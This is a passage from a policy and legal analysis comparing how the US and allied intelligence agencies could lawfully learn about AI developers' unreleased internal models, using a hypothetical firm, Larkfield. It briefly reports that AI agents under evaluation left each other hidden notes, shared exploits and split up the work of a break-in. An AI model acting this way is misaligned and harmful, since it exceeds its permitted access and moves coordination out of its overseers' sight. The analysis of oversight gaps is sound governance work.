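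The NSA cannot ask GCHQ to do this, because section 2.12 of Executive Order 12333 bars intelligence agencies from asking others to do what the order forbids. The section does not mention reports that GCHQ sends on its own initiative, but the NSA would find it as hard to justify keeping one as keeping a similar report from the Commerce Department. British law does little to stop GCHQ from sending such reports. Before GCHQ hands over material from bulk interception, a minister must be satisfied that the ally will apply similar safeguards, but only "to such extent (if any)" as the minister considers appropriate.

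British courts have looked at sharing in the opposite direction. After Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013, Liberty, Privacy International and other groups complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal that GCHQ was receiving messages from the NSA without proper legal safeguards. During the case the government disclosed part of its secret rules, which allowed an agency to ask the NSA for intercepted messages if it already had a warrant. The agency could also ask without one if it was not deliberately getting around British law, for example because GCHQ lacked the technical means to get the messages itself.

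In December 2014 the tribunal held that the arrangement was lawful now that the public knew these rules. In February 2015 it ruled that the arrangement had been unlawful before the disclosure because the government had kept the safeguards secret, not because it had received the NSA's material. This was the tribunal's first ruling against the intelligence agencies.

Section 9 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires a British agency to have a targeted warrant before it asks a foreign authority to intercept the communications of someone it believes to be in the British Islands. MI5 therefore could not avoid needing a warrant for Larkfield's London researchers by asking the NSA to intercept their communications. In any case, the NSA may not target a United States person's office in London just to learn about its research.

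A British AI developer with no American parent has less protection from the NSA, which may treat it as a foreign organisation abroad. If the NSA studied the developer for its own purposes and then offered the results to GCHQ, section 9 would not apply, because nobody in Britain had made a request. GCHQ would still be bound by its own statute, which allows it to obtain only the information it needs for its functions, whoever supplies it. It could therefore accept a report about a real threat, but it is doubtful that it could accept a general account of the company's progress.

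There is little public evidence that Britain or the United States uses the other to get round its own law. Parliament's intelligence committee investigated the allegation against GCHQ in 2013 and found that a minister had signed a warrant in every case where GCHQ had asked the Americans for the content of messages. The committee relied partly on what GCHQ told it, and its finding did not cover everything the NSA might share without being asked. The two countries also have a long-standing custom of avoiding spying on each other's citizens, but it is not legally binding. British ministers would have a commercial reason to insist on it for AI, since most of a British developer's competitors are American.

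## Germany, France, Canada and Australia compared

Ministers in Germany, France, Canada and Australia could ask their intelligence agencies about an unreleased model, as a British minister might ask MI5 about Osprey. Most of their lawyers would refuse, though the French ones might only hesitate. The outcome depends on which agency operates domestically, whether the law protects a domestic company as such, which purposes permit surveillance, and who must approve it.

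### Germany

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, answers to the Chancellor's office and collects information about other countries. The domestic service, the BfV, answers to the Interior Ministry. It and similar agencies in the 16 states watch extremists, terrorists and foreign spies inside Germany. The BfV has no police powers, so it cannot arrest a suspect or force its way into a company's offices.

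German companies have a constitutional right to private communications. Article 10 of the constitution, known as the Basic Law, protects the secrecy of letters and telecommunications, and Article 19 extends basic rights to domestic companies where the nature of the right allows it. A company counts as domestic if its managers run it from Germany, whoever owns the shares. In 2011 the Federal Constitutional Court extended this protection to companies from other EU countries in matters that EU law covers.

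The BND Act applies the same principle to foreign intelligence. When the BND monitors foreign traffic in bulk, it may not collect personal data from the communications of German citizens, domestic companies or anyone in Germany. It must use automatic filters to remove this data and must normally delete any that the filters miss.

Germany's parliament wrote an earlier version of the BND Act, which governs the foreign intelligence service, on the assumption that Article 10 of the constitution did not protect the communications of foreigners abroad. Reporters Without Borders and several journalists challenged it, and on 19 May 2020 the Constitutional Court ruled that the German state must respect the privacy of communications wherever it acts. The court allowed bulk monitoring to continue, but only for narrower purposes and under independent, court-like oversight. Larkfield still cannot rely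 on Article 10 because it is an American company, but the article does protect one of its engineers writing home from San Francisco.

Germany's parliament rewrote the BND Act in 2021. Since January 2022, an Independent Control Council, whose judicial members come from the country's highest federal courts, has had to approve bulk monitoring before it starts. The Act permits this monitoring for two purposes: to inform the government about foreign and security policy, and to detect dangers from abroad early. It forbids monitoring to gain a competitive advantage. The BND may therefore monitor a Chinese AI developer to brief the Chancellor, but not to help a German company compete with it.

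Since January 2024, new rules have governed when the BND may pass information to other authorities. In October 2024 the Constitutional Court found that a separate power to search traffic between Germany and other countries for signs of hacking had inadequate safeguards, and gave parliament until the end of 2026 to replace them. The court accepted the power's purpose, which could cover foreign hackers stealing a German company's model. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised a complete rewrite of the federal intelligence laws. The new laws would still have to respect Article 10, so they could not simply abolish the protection of German companies.

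Inside Germany, the BfV may intercept communications only under the G10 Act, which requires factual indications that someone is planning, committing or has committed a listed offence such as treason, spying, terrorism or some kinds of hacking. The BfV may monitor only the suspect and people who pass on the suspect's messages or whose phone line the suspect uses, and only if other methods would be hopeless or much more difficult. The Interior Ministry orders the surveillance for up to three months at a time. Except in an emergency, the G10 Commission, an independent panel appointed by parliament's intelligence overseers, must approve the surveillance before it starts.

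Aleph Alpha, a start-up from Heidelberg, is the obvious German company to test this on, although it may no longer count as an AI developer. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reported that it had already stopped competing to build large language models. On 16 September 2026 the Canadian AI developer Cohere announced that it had signed a merger agreement with Aleph Alpha, subject to final regulatory approvals. The Logic cites a report in the newspaper Handelsblatt that Cohere's shareholders would get 90% of the combined company. A news agency report in late October, the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere*, called the merger a takeover in effect.

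Aleph Alpha would keep its German protection under a Canadian owner as long as its managers still ran it from Germany. If a minister asked the BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence agency, how good the Heidelberg team's next model was, the agency would have no offence to name in an application to monitor the team. If one of the researchers was copying the model for a foreign intelligence service, the BfV could apply to monitor her, and it would then see whatever her colleagues sent her. For everyone else at the company, the BfV mainly gives advice on how to keep spies out.

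### France

France also has separate services for domestic intelligence (the DGSI) and foreign intelligence (the DGSE), while a military service, the DRSD, protects the defence industry. But French law has no equivalent of the German rule on domestic companies. Mistral, France's leading AI developer, has about the same protection from the DGSI as a foreign company with an office in Paris.

What matters in France is the purpose of the surveillance. Article L811-3 of the *Code de la sécurité intérieure*, the internal security code, dates from July 2015. It lets the services use surveillance to gather information for the "defence and promotion" of seven fundamental interests:

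1. national independence, the integrity of the territory and national defence
2. major foreign policy interests, France's European and international commitments, and the prevention of foreign interference
3. major economic, industrial and scientific interests
4. the prevention of terrorism
5. the prevention of attacks on republican institutions, the revival of banned groups, and serious collective violence
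6. the prevention of organised crime
7. the prevention of the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

A service that relies on the third interest does not have to suspect a crime or identify a foreign power. "Promotion" might also cover more than defence, such as helping a French company win a market. The main limit is the word "major", which the article doesn't define. The Constitutional Council reviewed the law before it took effect and still found the purposes precise enough, because parliament had drawn on interests that the criminal code already protected.

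French intelligence services need the Prime Minister's authorisation to use a surveillance technique. The minister responsible for the service sends the Prime Minister a written request that gives the technique, the purpose, the reasons and the people or places concerned. An oversight commission, the CNCTR, gives its opinion, usually within one to three days, before the Prime Minister decides. The commission has nine members: four from parliament, four from the highest courts and one technical expert. Most authorisations last up to four months.

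In France, the opinion of the oversight commission (CNCTR) does not bind the Prime Minister. But since 2021, if the Prime Minister authorises surveillance against the commission's advice, the case goes immediately to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, which has 24 hours to rule. The intelligence service must wait for the ruling unless the Prime Minister has ordered it to start at once because the matter is urgent. A company that suspects it is under surveillance can ask the CNCTR to check, and can then complain to the Council of State.

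French services monitored about 24,300 people in 2024, according to a summary of a parliamentary report by Theatrum Belli, a defence website. That total covers all seven interests, and terrorism was again the most common reason. The CNCTR's *Annual Report* (2025) describes growing use of the most intrusive techniques, including the collection of data from computers, which more than doubled in five years. This technique would matter most to an AI developer, because software on an engineer's laptop could copy a model's test results, whereas a phone tap might pick up her opinion of the model. The code permits it only when the service cannot get the information by another lawful means.

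The DGSI (2023) describes its economic work as detecting foreign interference that threatens strategic French companies. A report on economic warfare by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, describes the intelligence services as better resourced and more active in this work. In July 2024, parliament let the services test algorithms that look for signs of foreign interference in communications data. On this account, Mistral is a company to protect and its foreign contacts are the people to watch, but the wording of L811-3 doesn't require this approach.

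Mistral has many foreign contacts. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* that South Korea's Samsung led its September funding round, with an EU investment fund as co-leader. At that valuation, the whole round came to no more than about a seventh of the company. France generally reviews a purchase of an unlisted company in a sensitive field when an investor from outside the EU gains control or more than a quarter of the votes, so this round alone would probably not have given officials a formal reason to question Mistral.

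Suppose an American company privately offers to buy Mistral from its founders, and French ministers fear losing their best AI developer. Nobody has committed a crime, and the bidder is not working for a foreign government. The DGSI could still argue that losing Mistral would damage a major industrial interest, and ask to monitor the bidder's advisers in Paris or even the founders. The CNCTR would have to consider whether this surveillance was proportionate when the government could openly review the sale and block it. It might well accept surveillance of the advisers but object to tapping the founders.

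A minister who only wants to know what Mistral's unreleased model can do has a weaker case for surveillance. The "scientific interests" ground is broad enough to cover the question, so the DGSI's lawyers could not dismiss the request as quickly as their German counterparts would. They would still have to explain why the minister had not first asked Mistral, which supplies the French armed forces and has good commercial reasons to reply.

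### Canada

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) investigates threats to the country, and the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) intercepts foreign signals. Canada has no separate service for recruiting human sources abroad, so CSIS also collects some foreign intelligence inside Canada. The rules protect Canadian companies much more from CSIS's foreign intelligence collection than from its threat investigations.

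Section 12 of the CSIS Act covers threats. CSIS may collect information, as far as strictly necessary, on activities that it reasonably suspects of threatening Canada's security. The *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act* defines four kinds of threat:

- spying or sabotage against Canada or its interests
- foreign-influenced activities that harm Canada's interests and are secret, deceptive or threatening to someone
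- serious violence for political, religious or ideological ends
- unlawful secret attempts to undermine the constitutional government, or efforts to overthrow it by violence.

Being Canadian does not protect a company from investigation. If a Cohere researcher were sending model weights to a foreign ministry, CSIS could investigate her and might need Cohere's records. But a company's economic importance is not in itself a threat. A model that might be dangerous in anyone's hands does not clearly fit the list of threats either, unless someone is using it for spying, sabotage or political violence.

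The rules on foreign intelligence are much stricter. Under section 16 of the CSIS Act, the defence or foreign minister may ask CSIS to help collect information about foreign states and foreign persons. The help must relate to Canada's defence or international affairs, and CSIS may not direct it at Canadian citizens, permanent residents or companies incorporated in Canada. The requesting minister must personally sign the request, and the public safety minister must personally consent in writing. Unlike the American order, the section makes no exception for a Canadian company that a foreign government controls.

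CSIS once applied for warrants to collect intelligence on a foreign target and named Canadians among those whose communications it wanted to intercept. It argued that the ban on directing its help at Canadians didn't apply because the help was directed at the foreign target. Justice Anne Mactavish rejected this argument in the Federal Court's *Public Reasons for Order* (2012). She reasoned that section 16 already limited ministers' requests to foreign targets, so CSIS's reading would have left the separate ban with no effect. The law's French text, which uses the verb *viser* (to aim at), supported her view. The public version omits whether the Canadians were people or companies, but her interpretation covers both.

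The ruling left CSIS two ways to collect a Canadian company's messages. It may still intercept them incidentally while monitoring a foreign target, and nobody disputed that it could get a warrant in a threat investigation. The Federal Court's practice is to make CSIS list the people it already expects to intercept incidentally, so a judge can see before signing whether the list includes a company's staff.

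The history of the Act suggests another way for CSIS to learn about a Canadian company. In 1984 a member of parliament pointed out that foreigners could shield themselves by incorporating a company in Canada. Robert Kaplan, the minister responsible, agreed, and said the government would "go behind the corporation to the individuals who could be targeted". Mactavish took him to mean that CSIS could learn about a Canadian company by intercepting its foreign employees' communications. She did not have to approve this because her case did not depend on it. On Kaplan's view, though, CSIS might lawfully learn about Cohere by intercepting the communications of a German researcher on a work permit in Toronto. The intelligence would still have to concern Canada's defence or international affairs, and it would be hard to justify mere curiosity about a Canadian model on those grounds.

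Parliament changed these powers in June 2024. Section 16 had allowed CSIS to help collect foreign intelligence only "within Canada". This limit had become awkward because a foreigner in Ottawa may keep her email on a server abroad. *"Within Canada" in s 16 CSIS Act (foreign intelligence)* (2021) notes that parliament seems to have meant those words as an important limit, but it was unclear how they applied to communications that cross borders. CSIS may now collect information stored abroad, from inside Canada, if its target is in Canada or has left only temporarily. Parliament did not change the ban on directing this work at Canadian companies.

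*"Within Canada" in s 16 CSIS Act (foreign intelligence)* (2021) notes that Parliament seems to have meant "within Canada" as an important limit, but that its application to cross-border communications was unclear. CSIS may now collect such information from inside Canada if its target is in Canada or has only left temporarily. It still may not direct this work at Canadian companies.

The 2024 law also gave CSIS new ways to get information from companies, all with the Federal Court's approval, as the Government of Canada's *Amendments to CSIS Act Warrant Authorities* explains. A preservation order makes a company keep information for 90 days, and a production order makes it hand information over, though the law allows for judicial review. A single-use warrant lets CSIS carry out one search without proving that other methods would fail. An ordinary warrant, which can last up to a year and include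 interception, still requires that proof and a minister's approval. A production order could give CSIS the spying researcher's access logs without a tap on Cohere's network.

CSE is under a broader ban. The *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019) counts companies incorporated in Canada as Canadians, and forbids CSE to direct its foreign intelligence or cyber security work at a Canadian anywhere or at any person in Canada. The defence minister authorises interception that would otherwise break the law or intrude on Canadians' privacy, and the Intelligence Commissioner, a former judge, must approve the authorisation. CSE may help CSIS, but only with the powers CSIS has.

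The exceptions to CSE's ban are unusually relevant to AI. CSE may test and evaluate products, software and systems, including for vulnerabilities, so it could examine a Cohere model that is on sale, but the exception doesn't oblige Cohere to provide a model that isn't on sale. CSE may also analyse information to advise ministers on foreign investments. It may use public information, including data it has bought, unless a Canadian or a person in Canada has a reasonable expectation of privacy in it. The American definition of public information has no such exclusion.

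Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha would leave the two companies with different legal protections. CSE could not target Cohere's Toronto headquarters, but if Aleph Alpha remained a German company, CSE could in principle target it for foreign intelligence, even though it belonged to a Canadian group. The BND could not collect from Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, but Cohere's Toronto company would have no right of its own under Article 10.

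The Canadian government has an easier way to ask about Cohere's models, because it has become an investor. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung reports that the government was among the backers of an October 2026 funding round of up to 7 billion Canadian dollars, led by the German retail company Schwarz. No intelligence law prevents a shareholder from asking, though how much an investor may see depends on its agreement with the company.

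A pending Canadian bill, C-22, would add to the powers over service providers. It passed the House of Commons in June and went to the Senate (openparliament.ca, *Lawful Access Act, 2026*, 2026). According to the Government of Canada, the bill would require electronic service providers to maintain certain technical capabilities and would confirm that CSIS may act on information that people volunteer.

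### Australia

The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) works within Australia. Three other agencies collect foreign intelligence: the Australian Secret Intelligence Service (ASIS) through human sources, the Australian Signals Directorate through intercepted communications, and a geospatial agency through images.

The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) protects "security", which its 1979 Act defines as protection from spying, sabotage, politically motivated and communal violence, attacks on the defence system, foreign interference and serious threats to the borders. To intercept someone's communications for this purpose, ASIO applies to the Attorney-General, who must at least reasonably suspect the person of activities prejudicial to security. No judge or commission has to approve the interception first. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security,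 an independent official with strong powers to demand documents and question staff, reviews ASIO's work afterwards.

The Attorney-General may issue a warrant for ASIO to collect foreign intelligence inside Australia, on advice from the defence or foreign minister, in the interests of national security, foreign relations or "national economic well-being". But ASIO may not seek such a warrant to collect information about an Australian citizen or permanent resident, with an exception since 2021 for those acting for a foreign power.

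In ASIO's Act, "permanent resident" includes companies incorporated in Australia, unless a foreign power is in a position to control them. The Intelligence Services Act 2001, which governs the three foreign agencies, defines an "Australian person" as a citizen or permanent resident in the same sense, so the term covers most Australian companies. The exception is broader than the American one, because a company loses its Australian protection if a foreign government could control it, even if that government never does.

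An Australian foreign intelligence agency needs its minister's authorisation before it sets out to produce intelligence on an Australian person. The minister must be satisfied that the person is probably involved in a listed activity, such as acting for a foreign power, spreading weapons of mass destruction or committing certain serious crimes; AI research is not itself on the list. If the listed activity is a threat to security, the Attorney-General must also agree.

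No Australian company competes with the leading AI developers, so suppose that Larkfield opens a subsidiary in Sydney and moves some of Osprey's research there. The subsidiary is an Australian person, because its American parent is not a foreign power and the Gulf fund cannot control it. If an Australian minister worried that Larkfield's managers in San Francisco were planning to withdraw Heron from Australian hospitals, the Signals Directorate could treat those plans as foreign intelligence affecting Australia's economic well-being. But ASIO could not get a warrant to read the Sydney office's email for information about its research.

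### Testing and notification

Developers can avoid most of these questions by showing their models to a civilian body. France set up its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in January 2025. It brings together existing public bodies under the secretariat for defence and national security, which reports to the Prime Minister. The Prime Minister therefore oversees the testers and also authorises surveillance of French companies. Canada launched an AI safety institute in November 2024 with a strong emphasis on research, and Australia announced one a year later. Germany has relied more on its cyber security office, the BSI. None of these governments gave its testers a general power to demand an unreleased model.

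French and German companies also have duties under the EU's AI Act. A developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access for an evaluation. These duties apply to models that a developer puts on the European market, so they probably do not cover a model that Mistral uses only internally.

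### Economic interest as a reason for surveillance

| | Germany | France | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency at home | BfV, with offices in the states | DGSI, with the DRSD for the defence industry | CSIS | ASIO |
| Protection for a domestic company as such | Yes, under the constitution and the BND Act | No special status | Yes, against foreign intelligence collection, but not against threat investigations | Yes, against foreign intelligence collection, unless a foreign power could control the company |
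| Purposes that permit surveillance at home | Investigating listed offences, such as spying and terrorism | Seven national interests, including major economic, industrial and scientific ones | Four kinds of threat, and foreign intelligence about foreigners | Listed security threats, and foreign intelligence, mainly about foreigners |
| Who approves it | Interior Ministry and the G10 Commission | Prime Minister, after the CNCTR's opinion | A Federal Court judge, usually after a minister | Attorney-General |

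The countries differ most on whether economic interest alone can justify surveillance of a domestic company, which only France allows. Australia recognises economic well-being as a reason to collect foreign intelligence, but generally not about its own companies. Britain allows surveillance on economic grounds only when it also relates to national security and concerns people overseas.

The French rule lets a service state its real reason for a request, and the CNCTR can judge the request on that basis. Every government worries about its important companies, and an agency without an economic ground for surveillance may be tempted to describe a commercial worry as suspected spying. The rule also lets the DGSI act before anyone can prove that a foreign government is behind an approach to a company.

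French law gives the least protection to companies like Mistral. The more successful an AI developer becomes, the more easily officials can justify monitoring it by calling its research or ownership a major national interest. In Germany, a company's importance makes no difference until someone appears to have committed an offence. The CNCTR can limit monitoring in France by insisting on proportionality, but it has to apply that test to a purpose that parliament left very broad.

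Different rules would apply if the American bidder for Mistral sought an AI company in Germany, Australia or Canada instead. In Germany, the BfV would need signs of a listed offence before it could listen to the negotiations. In Australia, ASIO would need to suspect foreign interference or another threat to security. In Canada, CSIS could try to argue that a secret offer for Cohere was a clandestine foreign-influenced activity, but a judge would probably want more evidence than the ordinary secrecy of a takeover.

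## A test case: a powerful model used only inside the company

Suppose Osprey now does most of Larkfield's research and the company has decided never to release it. Larkfield's managers think rivals would learn too much from a public version, and Heron earns enough money without it. Nobody has stolen Osprey, it has not broken into anything, and Larkfield has told no one outside the company about it. The table shows what the US government would learn through each lawful channel.

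| Channel | Would it reveal Osprey? | How soon | In what detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and purchased data | Only by inference, unless an employee writes about it | Months, as buildings and hiring change | A rough figure for computing power |
| FISA order against Larkfield | No, because the company is not a lawful target | Never | None |
| Interception of foreigners | Only if a target happens to mention it | Unpredictable | Second-hand, usually with Larkfield's name masked |
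| FBI theft investigation | Only after someone steals files and Larkfield notices | Google took 19 months to notice | What the thief took |
| Executive Order 14409 | Only if Larkfield offers it | No timetable without a release date | Hacking ability, but not its share of the research |
| Agreement with the Commerce Department's testing Center | Only if Larkfield signs one and includes Osprey | When Larkfield chooses | Possibly thorough test results |
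| Export controls | Only if a rule covers Osprey and Larkfield applies for a licence | After the rule takes effect | Technical features and the staff who need access |
| State reporting laws | Perhaps, if Larkfield's annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Every three months to the state, and New York may forward summaries from January 2027 | A summary of risks that Larkfield writes |
| Whistleblower | Only if an employee comes forward | Unpredictable | Possibly full test results, though the NSA might have no ground for keeping them |
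| British government | Only if London finds out first and shares what it knows | Unpredictable | Whatever London has learned |

Almost every way to get a good account of Osprey depends on someone at Larkfield deciding to speak. Methods that don't need the company's help are likely to produce only an estimate of its chips or a rumour from Singapore.

The state laws are the only channel with a regular schedule. If Larkfield's staff use Osprey in New York and the state forwards its summaries, a federal official might see the first one in spring 2027.

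### How real the case is

AI developers routinely use their best models before anyone outside the company has heard of them. *Under the Radar*, a July 2026 paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, put these models about two months ahead of public ones as of early 2026. Staff need weeks to make a new model refuse harmful requests and to cut the cost of running it, and they use it for their own work in the meantime.

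A second estimate comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck and Anders guess that a job inside a leading AI developer is worth about as much as seeing outside information two and a half months early. Their figure covers safety methods and company attitudes as well as what models can do, so it measures something slightly different from the first estimate.

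The delay before release used to be longer. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. Buck and Anders think competition has since forced developers to release sooner. They expect the delay to grow again if one company's AI speeds up its research enough to put it clearly ahead, as in Larkfield's case, because that company would be under less pressure to release.

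According to the America First Policy Institute, Anthropic reports that its staff each produced eight times as much production code in the second quarter of 2026 as the average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of it. Code is only part of research, and these figures do not show who chose the experiments or judged the results. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

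Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) called the governance of internal models a "critical blind spot" more than a year before the best public example of the problem. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that an unreleased OpenAI model played a part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when AI agents in an evaluation of that model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes became a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work. The break-in became public in July.

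No public evidence shows that any developer has a model like Osprey, which does most of the research and will never go on sale. When Buck and Anders wrote, Anthropic had no plans to release its Mythos model either, but it published the model's test results about a month after staff started using it. If a developer kept such a model secret, outsiders would find no evidence of it, so the lack of known cases is weak reassurance. The America First Policy Institute points to Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, which has never released a model. The institute says the government cannot see any of the company's work.

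### What the June 2026 measures miss

The America First Policy Institute supports the executive order and the export controls on Anthropic, but argues that they share an "undisclosed-models loophole". The order's 30 days count back from a planned release. The export controls named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so Anthropic's foreign staff could have switched to a stronger successor. The institute cites reports that one finished training in late June. The Commerce Department's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI also count back from a public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

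The institute's main fear is theft. If China stole an internal-only model, it might have a better hacking tool than any that defenders of American networks had seen. The institute also worries that staff could misuse the model, and suggests that perhaps half the researchers at top companies are unvetted Chinese citizens. That figure is a guess at the upper limit, but the concern doesn't depend on it, because an American employee could misuse a model too.

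It offers three remedies:

1. **A wider reading of the voluntary framework.** The order already provides for talks about whether a model "under development" is covered. Officials could treat this as access to any model that matches or beats the company's best on the classified hacking test, whatever its stage of development.
2. **Compulsory access.** The President could require top companies to submit such models to the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies as soon as they reach that level.
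3. **Regular reports.** Companies would tell the same agencies and the Center, perhaps monthly, how their best internal models score, how much computing power those models use and what weaknesses they have. This could be voluntary or compulsory.

Larkfield could still decline under the first remedy. It also could not run a classified test itself, so it would have to hand over Osprey to learn whether the framework covered the model. The second remedy would remove Larkfield's choice, but the institute does not identify a statute that would let the President impose it. Ball and Frazier's objection to compulsory testing under the Defense Production Act would also apply.

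Reports would help the White House official most. The computing power Larkfield uses to run Osprey would give some idea of how much work the model does, which no hacking test could show.

The proposed threshold is a poor fit for Osprey, though, because a model could be brilliant at designing experiments but mediocre at breaking into networks. The institute would add tests for other dangers, such as biological weapons, as those abilities grow. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) instead proposes that developers report on models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data or evaluating other models. Osprey would meet that definition as soon as it was put to work, whatever its test scores.

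Two other proposals would improve the existing system without directly closing the gap. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and $59.2 million a year for the Commerce Department's Center, which received $10–20 million in 2025. It would also have the White House science office prepare a plan for compulsory reporting and testing in case voluntary sharing breaks down.

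One possible basis for that plan is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which the government used to carry out 17 industry assessments between 2018 and 2024. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically, and it let those parts lapse in September 2025.

Officials would have difficulty knowing when to use the plan. They would notice if a developer stopped sharing tests of the models it sells, but if it never mentioned a model it used only internally, they would have no sign that sharing had broken down. Of the measures Egan and colleagues propose, whistleblower protection is the most likely to alert them.

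The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the NSA both sets the hacking standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Larkfield might be more willing to submit Osprey to a system like this, but it would not be required to.

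### Keeping the limits and accepting the gap

Civil liberties groups and opponents of AI licensing both lean towards leaving things as they are, for different reasons. Guariglia (2026), in a statement for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that the government has used secret readings of national security law to spy on Americans unconstitutionally, and that AI makes such surveillance more powerful. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Neither argued that government ignorance of internal-only models is good in itself.

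They argue that the gap is small and closing it would be dangerous. The public can test a typical model two months after its company starts using it internally. But if an agency may investigate a company with no foreign ties because its product is important, it could investigate a drug maker or a bank for the same reason. Narrow exceptions also tend to grow. Just Security describes how the Trump administration designated foreign groups as terrorist organisations, which created openings to investigate Americans with even remote connections to them.

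This is a strong argument against letting the NSA spy on Larkfield. It is a much weaker argument for the government knowing nothing about the model, because it depends on a release that Larkfield does not plan. Congress could also require open reports without changing any limit on surveillance.

### Compulsory reports to a civilian body

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill to do this in July 2026. Trahan told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would define a large developer as one that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Every three months, large developers would have to send a new under secretary at the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks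 from their internal use of models. All developers above the 10²⁶ threshold would have to report any theft of a model's weights within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt.

The biggest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers. The verifiers could see unredacted records, would cover internal use, and would report to the government at least twice a year. If Larkfield met those thresholds, the government would get its first independent account of the risks from Osprey. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

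The bill would not cover some companies. A developer that sells nothing has no revenue, so a company like Safe Superintelligence could spend billions on a model and never have to submit a quarterly summary. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill would also override state reporting laws, so states could not require reports from the companies it leaves out. State attorneys general who opted in could receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the rules.

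Critics of civilian oversight also doubt that the government has enough experts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that a different plan, for compulsory tests before release, would bind developers only as far as the Center's staffing allowed. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put compulsory evaluations in the Energy Department instead. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes the department's supercomputers and experience with national security research, but expects civil liberties groups and industry to question the choice.

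None of this is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

### Compulsory access for the intelligence agencies

The America First Policy Institute is the clearest supporter of this position, through its second remedy. War on the Rocks (2025) published a broader argument that transparency alone cannot manage the threat and that the government should treat AI developers as strategic national assets.

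The argument for giving the NSA access is that it could use the model in ways a regulator could not. It could compare Osprey's hacking methods with those of foreign spies and start repairing government networks before anyone who stole the model could use it. A summary of the model's risks would not help with those repairs. The Cipher Brief column on internal models warns that Chinese hackers might otherwise know more about America's most advanced AI than American leaders do.

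But under compulsory access, the NSA could use the model as a weapon as well as a source of warning, and Larkfield could no longer protect itself by refusing or setting terms. The government has already punished one developer, as a customer, for refusing its demands. Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, recounts how the Pentagon cancelled its use of Claude and turned to OpenAI after Anthropic would not allow unrestricted use. A statute could reduce the danger by forbidding the NSA to use a submitted model for anything but defence, and by letting outside assessors check that it complied.

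### Narrow secret collection

Nobody appears to publicly defend secret collection on American AI developers. The Cipher Brief column comes close when it argues that the government should understand even models that developers never intend to release, but it recommends that officials work openly with the companies.

A reasonable case for surveillance is that every other proposal relies on the developer to admit that a model exists, and a developer with something terrible to hide has the most reason to lie. An open demand would also alert the developer, which could then destroy the evidence. Congress could therefore let a judge approve surveillance for a few weeks, on specific evidence that a company was hiding a model able to cause mass deaths. It could also forbid any other use of what the agency collected. The Keith decision left room for such a rule, and British law might already allow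 a warrant on similar evidence.

The trouble is that the specific evidence would usually come from an employee or an accident, and by then inspectors or the police could often act on it. If a reporting law made it a crime to lie about Osprey, the FBI could investigate the lie without any new intelligence power. Secret surveillance might also deprive the government of its best source, because engineers who thought an agency was reading their email would be less willing to talk to it.

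Secret collection is therefore hard to justify before Congress has tried compulsory reporting. Once Congress has tried it, the remaining case for secret collection would be a company that lied and left too little evidence for a criminal court to act on, but somehow enough for an intelligence judge to approve a wiretap.

### What the disagreement is about

People who disagree about these remedies often disagree first about how fast a danger could grow unseen. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models anyone can download trail closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months. If internal models are two months ahead of publicly available closed ones, anyone could download a model with Osprey's hacking skills about eight or nine months after Larkfield's staff first used Osprey. Defenders who noticed the danger only when a publicly available closed model matched Osprey would still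 have about six months to prepare.

That calculation assumes a steady pace of development. If Osprey shortens the time to each successor, two months could cover several generations of models, and a quarterly summary could be out of date before anyone read it. Someone who expects this has good reason to want continuous access, while someone who doubts it can be content with reports.

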